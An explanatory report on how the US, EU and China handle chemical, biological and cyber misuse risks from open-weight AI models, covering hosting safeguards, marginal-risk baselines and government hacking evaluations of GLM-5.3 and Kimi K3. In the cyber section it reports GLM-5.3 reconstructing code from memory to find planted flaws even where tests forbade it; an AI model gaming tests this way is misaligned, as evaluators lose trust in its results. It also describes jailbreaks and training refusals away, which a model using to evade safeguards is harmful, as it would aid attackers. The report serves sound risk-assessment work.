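# Open-weight AI models and rules against chemical, biological and cyber misuse in the United States, the European Union and China

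## What is an open-weight model, and why does it matter for misuse?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Most people instead use AI as a service, sending text over the internet to a model that its developer keeps on its own servers. The developer can monitor what users ask and cut a user off. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot monitor or cut off people who run their own copies.

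The United States, the European Union and China all promote open-weight models. All three also have laws or voluntary guidance meant to keep AI from helping anyone carry out a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Both policies apply when a developer releases a model.

### Weights, and degrees of openness

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program. The program splits text into small units called tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then combines these lists with the weights through many rounds of multiplication and addition to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Training is the expensive part, in which the developer adjusts the weights over trillions of tokens of example text until the predictions are good. Anyone with the file, the program and enough computing power can then run the finished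 model without the developer's help.

Outsiders can use a closed model, such as one of the American company Anthropic's Claude Fable models, only through a service its developer controls. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an open-weight model. Since late August 2026, anyone has been able to download its 753 billion parameters, or weights, from Hugging Face, the main public repository for such files. At two bytes per parameter, they take up about 1.5 terabytes, so running the full model requires a server with several specialised chips. Others soon began to adapt the model. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), later listed 37 quantised versions, which store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, and three fine-tuned versions, which their makers had trained further on their own data.

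"Open source" is a stricter term, though people disagree about how much stricter. Ordinary software is open source if its licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it. GLM-5.3 narrowly fails that test. According to *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian company noze, the model's licence follows the permissive MIT text almost word for word but adds one condition. A business whose group takes in more than $10 billion a year must pass a security review by Z.ai before selling access to the model. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has the plain MIT licence and meets the test.

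The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Besides a licence, its definition requires the complete training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle published in 2025 with its data and code, is an example. Legal texts use still other definitions.

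For misuse, the weights matter more than the other parts of a model release. *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argues that access to the weights is what lets someone repurpose a model (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). Scientists need the training data to understand why a model behaves as it does, but someone who only wants the model's help with an attack can do without it.

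### Chemical, biological and cyber misuse

Misuse here means deliberately using a model to cause harm. Chemical misuse means seeking help to make, obtain or disperse a toxic substance as a weapon. Biological misuse means seeking help to grow, alter or spread pathogens or toxins. Official documents often group chemical and biological weapons with radiological and nuclear ones as CBRN. Cyber misuse ranges from finding flaws in software and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) to carrying out an entire intrusion into someone else's network.

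The wording of a request often does not reveal its purpose. Security staff look for the same flaws as intruders, and vaccine researchers study viruses that a terrorist might want. Developers therefore have to guess the purpose, and many safeguards on closed models exist to make that guess or to correct it afterwards.

### What a developer can do while it hosts the model

Anthropic had to use nearly all of the available controls in the first month after it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It released Claude Mythos 5 at the same time, and the two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic kept this split for the 5.1 versions in September, according to Axios'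 *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Controlling who gets access is thus itself a safeguard, and it depends on keeping the weights private.

Anthropic placed classifiers around Fable 5. These are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past the filter would still be far from anything useful to an attacker. It also monitored use of the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a rule of keeping customers' data for 30 days, which lets staff study jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and shut down attacks that succeed. A company that hosts a model can also close the account of anyone it catches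 misusing it.

Anthropic used the remaining two controls, updating and withdrawal, within days. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. It then trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic objected throughout that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and it may well have been right that the order was excessive. But it was able to carry out the order in an evening, on a product with hundreds of millions of users.

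Updates also let a developer launch with a crude safeguard and loosen it later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company launched with a very broad biology filter, then spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules with outside experts and retraining it to let more harmless work through.

None of this makes a closed model safe. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), Stanford computer scientist James Landay says that intruders can breach closed systems, which can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. The advantage of hosting is that the developer can act after something goes wrong.

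### What ends when the weights are public

Publication takes most of these controls out of the developer's hands.

| Control | Once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | Requests and answers on a private copy never reach the developer |
| Filtering classifiers | A commercial host may still run them; people with their own copy can leave them out |
| Vetting and banning users | A private copy needs no account, so there is nothing to refuse or close |
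| Updating safeguards | The developer can publish a better version, but existing copies stay as they are |
| Withdrawal | The developer can take down its own download page, but not other people's copies |
| Training the model to refuse | The refusals come with the weights, but users can often train them away |

The safeguard in the last row is the only one in the table that comes with the downloaded file, and evaluators have found it weak. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused, mostly when asked to take apart compiled software, but complied after the testers asked again a few times. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, seemed to resist jailbreaks better than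 other Chinese open-weight models. It added that such resistance offers no assurance once people host a model themselves, because they can then bypass the safeguards however well these stand up to prompts. Researchers are trying to make safeguards in the weights survive further training, with more promising results in some fields than in others.

These losses are only partial in practice, because many people use open-weight models through commercial hosts, which can monitor use and ban users much as a developer can. The size of the largest models pushes their users towards such hosts. NTIA's *AI Model Weights*, a chapter of a 2024 US government report, notes that big or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how much a legal takedown request can achieve. Still, a person planning an attack has good reason to avoid a host that monitors use, and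 can instead rent computing power to run the model themselves.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because a copy works as well as the original and does not expire. Hugging Face can delete a file, but anyone who already has it can pass it on. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which users send pieces of the file to one another and no single party controls distribution. Licences do not solve this problem, because breach of contract will not deter someone willing to release a pathogen. Meta's terms for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but according to Özcan and colleagues, the models were allegedly used in Chinese military work anyway.

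A developer's last chance to act comes before it publishes the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai announced a two-week delay to the release of GLM-5.3's weights, after finding that the model's hacking ability had grown faster than it expected. Z.ai used the delay to test and strengthen its controls. Two weeks is a short time to find every problem, and a jailbreak or fine-tuning method invented later will still work on copies people have already downloaded.

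### Why governments want open models anyway

The clearest benefit of open weights is privacy, because a hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patients' or customers' data to anyone. NTIA points out that users can also train a published model further on a language or culture that the original data covered poorly, with far less money and expertise than a new model would require. AISI adds that a downloaded model is dependable to build on because no provider can alter or discontinue it.

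Open-weight models also tend to be cheap, for attackers as well as for other users. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices. The gap was smaller between Opus 4.6, at $15.17, and GLM-5.2, at $6.12.

Researchers, including those working on safety, need weights to study what happens inside a model, and part of AISI's work depends on them. In the Stanford HAI article, Landay complains that weights alone are not enough, because without the training data nobody outside the company can trace where a model's assumptions came from.

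Nobody has measured the economic value of open-weight models well, and studies of it are scarce. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% of GDP worldwide in the long run, but they present it as a parallel. The case for open models rests more on strategy than on such figures.

The strategic argument for open-weight models is that they reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. When Anthropic switched off its models in June 2026, customers everywhere lost them because of a decision in Washington. Landay saw this as a preview of how access to closed models could become leverage in a trade dispute. A European ministry running GLM-5.3 on its own servers would not face that risk, though it might have other worries about using a Chinese model. The power to withdraw a model protects against misuse but also makes foreign customers nervous, and a government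 cannot easily gain independence from a supplier without giving up that protection.

### The official bodies

Three of the American bodies that deal with this problem are part of the Department of Commerce. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advises the president on communications and information policy, and wrote the 2024 report on open weights. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops technical standards and guidance, most of it voluntary for companies. Within NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests American and foreign models for risks to national security. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISI in June 2025. NIST's page for the center now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is the US government's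 new term for AI. The center published most of its work on open models as CAISI.

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests advanced models but does not regulate them. Its measurements also inform debate in other countries. The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, drafts technical standards and has published frameworks that set out the risks of AI. China's Ministry of Commerce administers export controls, which can cover technology as well as goods.

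These bodies can act against a developer before it publishes a model and against a commercial host afterwards. Prosecutors can charge an attacker, but usually only once the harm is done. In between, nobody oversees private copies on machines that officials don't know about. Can a government promote models that can't be recalled while also prohibiting their misuse?

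## What is marginal risk, and how does the choice of baseline decide it?

The answer depends partly on how much harm a release adds. Attackers already have web search, closed models and older open-weight models, so some attacks would succeed even if nobody published anything new. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond a stated baseline, meaning the state of affairs that an assessor compares it with:

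marginal risk = risk with the release − risk in the baseline

Marginal risk can be large, and it can be negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers. For one kind of attack, the risk with the release and the baseline risk are each roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm a successful attempt does. A release can change all three, though the examples below concern the chance of success.

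### NTIA's three comparisons

In its 2024 report on open weights, NTIA defined marginal risks as those that publicly available weights add, compared with closed models or with other technologies. The report dealt with dual-use foundation models, a term from a 2023 executive order, since revoked, for broadly capable models that could pose serious security risks. A risk from such a model had to pass three comparisons to count as marginal:

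- Closed models: the risk must be greater when the weights are public than when they are not.
- Existing technologies and less capable models: the risk must exceed what people can already do with tools such as search engines, or with AI models that fall outside the definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
- Weights that are already public: the risk must come from future releases, over and above the models people can download today.

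The last comparison is included because no rule can recall existing copies. NTIA considered it most relevant to policies that would restrict releases, so a programme to strengthen defences, for example, might not have to meet that test.

Commenters as different as Meta, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security supported marginal risk analysis. It keeps policymakers from blaming open models for risks that exist anyway. If a search engine gives an attacker the same help, banning the model hurts its other users and barely hinders the attacker. NTIA added that it is not wise to distribute an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems exist. The three comparisons cannot account for that caveat, however, because a model exactly as dangerous as one already in circulation adds no marginal risk under the third.

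### The six-step framework

The best-known method for assessing marginal risk comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The 25 authors were mostly academics, but some worked for companies with a stake in open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. They adapted threat modelling, a routine exercise in computer security, into six steps. One of their own examples was the use of AI to find flaws in software automatically:

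1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. Here, the attackers range from lone hackers to states.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had free hacking toolkits and fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs until something breaks. They also need only one flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them.
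3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations layer their security so that one flaw does not expose everything, search for flaws themselves, and pay outsiders who report them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open model. Nor was a closed model clearly safer, since its host would struggle to tell a malicious search from a legitimate one.
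5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk. Defenders could use language models too, and researchers had already used them to extend the reach of a popular fuzzer.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

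Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk of cyber misuse was low. Using the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, where open models had already done clear harm and good defences seemed hard to find. Their cyber conclusion dates from February 2024, when open-weight models were far weaker at hacking than those AISI has since tested. The sixth step is useful partly because it lists what to recheck when a conclusion may be out of date.

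They also applied the framework to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. For instance, researchers might show that an open model gives accurate information about pandemic pathogens but not check whether the same information is on the internet. Their study could still be right about the danger, but it wouldn't establish that open models increased it. On this account, much of the disagreement arose because researchers had covered different steps and made different assumptions.

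The framework does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. It also leaves the baseline open. Its fourth step allows a comparison with the world as it is or with a hypothetical one, such as a world where the developer offers the same model only as a hosted service.

### One release, three answers

These invented figures illustrate how the choice of baseline affects marginal risk. People succeed at a harmful task 10% of the time with only web search, 12% with a safeguarded closed model and 25% with the best earlier open-weight model. With a new open-weight model, they succeed 30% of the time.

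| Baseline | Success in the baseline | Success with the new model | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 10% | 30% | 20 percentage points |
| Safeguarded closed model | 12% | 30% | 18 percentage points |
| Best earlier open-weight model | 25% | 30% | 5 percentage points |

All three subtractions are correct. The 20 points are the new model's advantage over a world without AI. If the closed model is otherwise as capable as the new one, the developer could prevent 18 points by hosting its model instead of publishing it. If a government blocked this one release, only 5 points would disappear, because attackers would use the earlier model instead. Under NTIA's third comparison, those 5 points are what matter to a government considering a restriction.

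The figures used in the comparison need as much scrutiny as the baseline. The closed model's 12% holds only while its safeguards work. If a jailbreak raised that figure to 28%, publishing the weights would add 2 percentage points instead of 18. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are intrinsically safer.

The 30% could also be wrong if testers measured the new model with its refusals intact. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that assessors should measure the most a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights by fine-tuning them. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3.

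Even with perfect measurements, the 5-point figure assumes that every attacker would otherwise use the best earlier model. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examine the similar assumption that a company can weaken its safeguards without adding risk once a competitor offers an equally capable model with weaker ones. For misuse, they say, this holds only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using the two together. They doubt each condition, especially the last. An attacker who did not know about the earlier open-weight model might have relied on web search, in which case the new release adds 20 points for them.

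### Small steps

Comparing each release with the latest model has a worse problem when releases keep coming, because small increases add up. Suppose the chance of success starts at 10%, each of ten successive open-weight releases adds 3 points, and a rule forbids any release from adding more than 5. If the assessor compares each release with the one before, all ten pass and the chance of success rises to 40%. If the assessor always compares with the original 10%, only the first passes, because the second would raise the chance to 16%, which is 6 points above the baseline.

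*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this as a choice between a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, and a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use. A developer could therefore move from the stricter pre-AI baseline to the looser post-AI one without changing its stated limit.

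*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attacks the concept more bluntly. It argues that a developer whose next model would exceed a limit on marginal risk can split the improvement into smaller releases and reach the same level of risk. Limiting the rate of increase would prevent this for one developer, but increases add up across the industry, so if ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total is 10%.

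The post also objects on moral grounds that a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic could not excuse itself by pointing to another that was just as careless. This analogy fits accidents better than misuse. A second careless laboratory nearly doubles the danger, since either could leak a virus, but a second open-weight model of equal capability may add little, because attackers could use the first instead. The concept of marginal risk is most defensible in such cases, provided that attackers can in fact switch between the models and the new one is no better.

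A commenter on the post tried to show how small one developer's share of the risk can be, using an example in which superintelligent AI escapes control. With two developers, the chance of everyone dying was 86.4%, and a third raised it by only 2.88 percentage points. The post's author accepted that an earlier estimate of each developer's share had been too simple. But the calculation still illustrates the original complaint, because a rule based only on the added 2.88 points would let the third developer proceed.

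Competition makes the steps harder to stop. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's policy said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI reserved a similar right, but promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the other developer. Meta would place a model in its most serious risk category only if an attack would not happen without "this particular model". Taken literally, this means that each dangerous model another developer releases makes Meta's own models less likely to fall into that category.

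Williams and colleagues fear that under such rules the least careful company will set the standard for everyone. That company can fix or withdraw a closed model, which restores the old baseline, but an open-weight model stays in the baseline permanently.

In August 2025, for example, OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models after concluding that they were not substantially more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that this baseline changes as other developers release models, and that nobody outside the company oversaw the comparison. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released open-weight models of similar ability without publishing comparable evaluations. However, OpenAI also fine-tuned its models for harmful purposes and reported that even these versions stayed below its threshold for high capability,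 which did not depend on what others had released.

### Measuring the difference

Evidence about marginal risk tends to come late. NTIA noted that most research examines models that are already public, which helps establish a baseline but is of little use for predicting the risks of the next release. Evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the weights are out. Özcan and colleagues add that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and want developers to demonstrate that a model is safe before releasing it, regardless of what others have done. This would shift the burden of proof to developers, who would still have to decide what counts as a convincing demonstration.

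Testing a model before publication helps, but small differences are hard to detect. In a trial, one group could attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task with the baseline tools while another group uses the new model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 60 people in each group. For a rise from 25% to 30%, they would need about 1,250. Comparing a release with the latest model therefore makes its marginal risk look smaller and much more expensive to measure.

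Those small differences can matter. If a successful attack would kill a million people, raising a single attempt's chance of success by one percentage point adds 10,000 expected deaths. A trial that finds "no significant difference" may have been far too small to rule out an increase of that size. Williams and colleagues point out that absolute risk is no easier to estimate, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances.

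### Fixed baselines and absolute limits

A fixed baseline captures risk that builds up in small steps, but it also attributes to each new release the risk added by earlier ones. By the time the tenth model in the example is ready, nine others are public, so blocking it prevents at most 3 points of risk while denying legitimate users all of its benefits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, raises the related concern in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that a developer that keeps to a historical standard could fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards. It also acknowledges that a moving baseline may allow "risk creep".

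Both points are right, because the two baselines suit different decisions. Comparing a model with its latest predecessor shows whether stopping its release would achieve much. To judge whether the total risk is tolerable, someone has to keep a fixed reference point and track how much risk has accumulated since. Governments are better placed than a single developer to do this for a whole industry.

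An absolute threshold requires no baseline. Under it, a model that can do a certain dangerous thing should not be released without adequate safeguards, whatever else is available. Ideally the threshold would apply to risk itself, such as a maximum yearly chance of a catastrophe. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the research, notes that AI companies' frameworks, unlike those in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk. They mostly rely on what a model can do, which is easier to test. There is also less reason to keep to an absolute threshold once another developer has released an open-weight model that crosses it, though keeping to it still avoids adding a second, possibly better, tool.

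Under either method, the total risk can stop rising without a ban on any release. Better defences, such as software patches or checks on orders for synthetic DNA, can reduce an attacker's chance of success with every model, including those already public.

Expert opinion has become more cautious about the concept of marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that assessors should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk. A year later, its successor called this "one approach", said it was complex in practice, and warned that increases in risk that each seem acceptable can add up to a substantial one. It recommended that developers test open-weight models as they would closed ones, and then test what attackers could achieve by fine-tuning them.

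The framework by Tse and colleagues, from November 2026, combines the two methods. The testing a release needs depends on how capable the model is relative to the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simplified evaluation and self-governance. Fixed "red lines" also apply, and a developer should suspend the release of any model that crosses one. Developers should also periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed what is safe to release.

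The sliding scale is somewhat suspect because closed models improve so fast that a model that matched the best of them in January might be well below them by December and still be just as useful to an attacker. An attacker also may not be able to use every capability of a safeguarded closed model. The red lines and periodic reviews therefore have to catch whatever the scale misses. How much that will be is uncertain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the added risk of open-weight models, compared with closed ones, among the things that are still unclear.

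## How much cyber risk do released weights add?

Cyber misuse is the easiest kind to test, because a model can attack a simulated network without harming anyone. Government institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan have measured how well recent open-weight models hack. Their tests mainly help estimate one part of marginal risk, the chance that an attack succeeds, and reveal little about how many people will attempt one. Testers often express the result as a capability gap, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model with similar results.

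### The gap in mid-2026

AISI's July 2026 study of the gap used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each covering one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen need a technical background but little security experience, and the eight hardest need at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task.

The second kind was a simulated attack on a whole network. The main simulation, "The Last Ones", uses an imitation corporate network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

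On the short tasks, at every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap with closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models it had tested from January to September 2025.

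That range understates how far behind the other open-weight model in the study, DeepSeek V4-Pro, is. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the leaders at hacking. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

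A full run on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

CAISI, the American testing centre, reached a similar estimate by a different method. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) relies partly on ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI checks each exploit for 16 capabilities, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes on the target (arbitrary code execution). The score is the percentage of these capabilities that the model achieves across all the flaws. The other main benchmark consists of hacking puzzles from a university training platform.

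| Model | ExploitBench | Hacking puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI then combines several benchmarks into one score, using a statistical method that allows for some tasks being harder than others. On this scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten:

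ratio of odds = 10^(difference in score / 400)

If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model scoring 400 points higher has a 91% chance. GLM-5.2's combined score was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, so the gap was about four months. In late 2025 the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, was further behind. CAISI found that it solved 40% of the tasks on Cybench, an older benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5 and 46.9% for Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months older than Kimi K2 Thinking.

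### Kimi K3

Moonshot released its next major model, Kimi K3, as a service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it together and published their results between those dates. They found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but well short of the leading closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
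| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones" | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released models had done so before, all of them closed, and the two best succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, but it shows that the attack is possible with this model, and an attacker can keep trying.

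Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, and GLM-5.2's were similar. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused when testers simply gave it ten ExploitBench tasks. An attacker doesn't need to state a purpose, so those refusals offer little protection even before anyone alters the weights.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights two weeks later. CAISI reported on 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the best at hacking of the open-weight models it had evaluated, but about four months behind the American frontier on its combined benchmarks, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

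Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with its own Claude Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April and judged too dangerous for general release. Out of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working exploit in 50 and Mythos Preview in 56. In a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

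Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. But CAISI's estimate supports it, since Mythos Preview appeared in April, four months before GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3's 50 out of 410 and Kimi K3's 0 out of 41 are not directly comparable, though, because they come from different testers. The leading models in the joint test of Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on about half of the tasks, while Mythos Preview produced a complete exploit in 14% of Anthropic's attempts. Either Anthropic's test was harder or Mythos Preview was weaker than those leaders.

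Two newer evaluations of GLM-5.3 came out at the end of October. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploit code, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Irregular, a company that assesses AI models for security risks, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multistage attacks based on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once, Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

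### Why Z.ai's scores look better

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat the best American models on the CyberGym benchmark. It scored 84.5%, against 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But Z.ai also reported that GLM-5.3 scored well below Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, at 54.4% against 78.0%.

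CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws, and ExploitBench tests whether it can turn a flaw into a working exploit. Open-weight models have come closer to closed ones at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In two private evaluations in June, GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI, however, measured a wide gap in building exploits. CyberGym may also have become too easy to separate the best models, since all three scored within a percentage point of one another.

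Memory could also be part of the explanation. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 by planting flaws in open-source code and asking the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, reconstructing the original code from memory had helped the model, because this makes a planted change much easier to spot. GLM-5.3 kept doing this in separate tests that expressly forbade it. Closed models also remember code, so the effect does not necessarily favour GLM-5.3, but a high score for finding flaws in well-known software may not carry over to software the model has never seen, such as a company's private code.

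Z.ai's 54.4% on ExploitBench looks much higher than Anthropic's 50 out of 410, or 12%, mostly because of the scoring. Z.ai gave partial credit for each capability an exploit achieved and pooled the results from three revisions of the test, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. Z.ai's figure is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, although pooling raises it somewhat. Z.ai and its outside testers therefore differ little on exploits.

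### How long defenders have

The gap gives defenders time to prepare. While only a closed model has a certain ability, its developer can limit access to people who protect important software. They can use the model to find and fix flaws before anyone can find the same ones with an open-weight model. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in this way, and selected defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues, before GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August.

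Once a flaw is found, somebody still has to write the patch, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. A hospital that updates its systems once a year gets no benefit from a four-month warning. Defenders outside the selected group also have to wait, and an open-weight model can be the first capable tool they get. Axios reported in August that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after the safeguards on American models had blocked its requests. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, and it has offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

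The length of the warning depends on the test:

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, combined benchmarks, in EconoTimes | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, index of cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

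The last estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. It differs from the others on an important point, whether GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview. A lag of six or seven months would put GLM-5.3 level with closed models from around February, before Mythos Preview, whereas a four-month lag would mean it has caught up. Anthropic's direct comparison supports the four-month estimate, at least for exploits, but Epoch AI's index covers more benchmarks.

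These figures measure how long open-weight models took to reach a level that closed models had already passed. They do not forecast future gaps, because closed models do not improve at a steady rate. For example, Epoch AI calculated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in its cyber index. AISI warned in July that its estimate, based on closed models released up to February, could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

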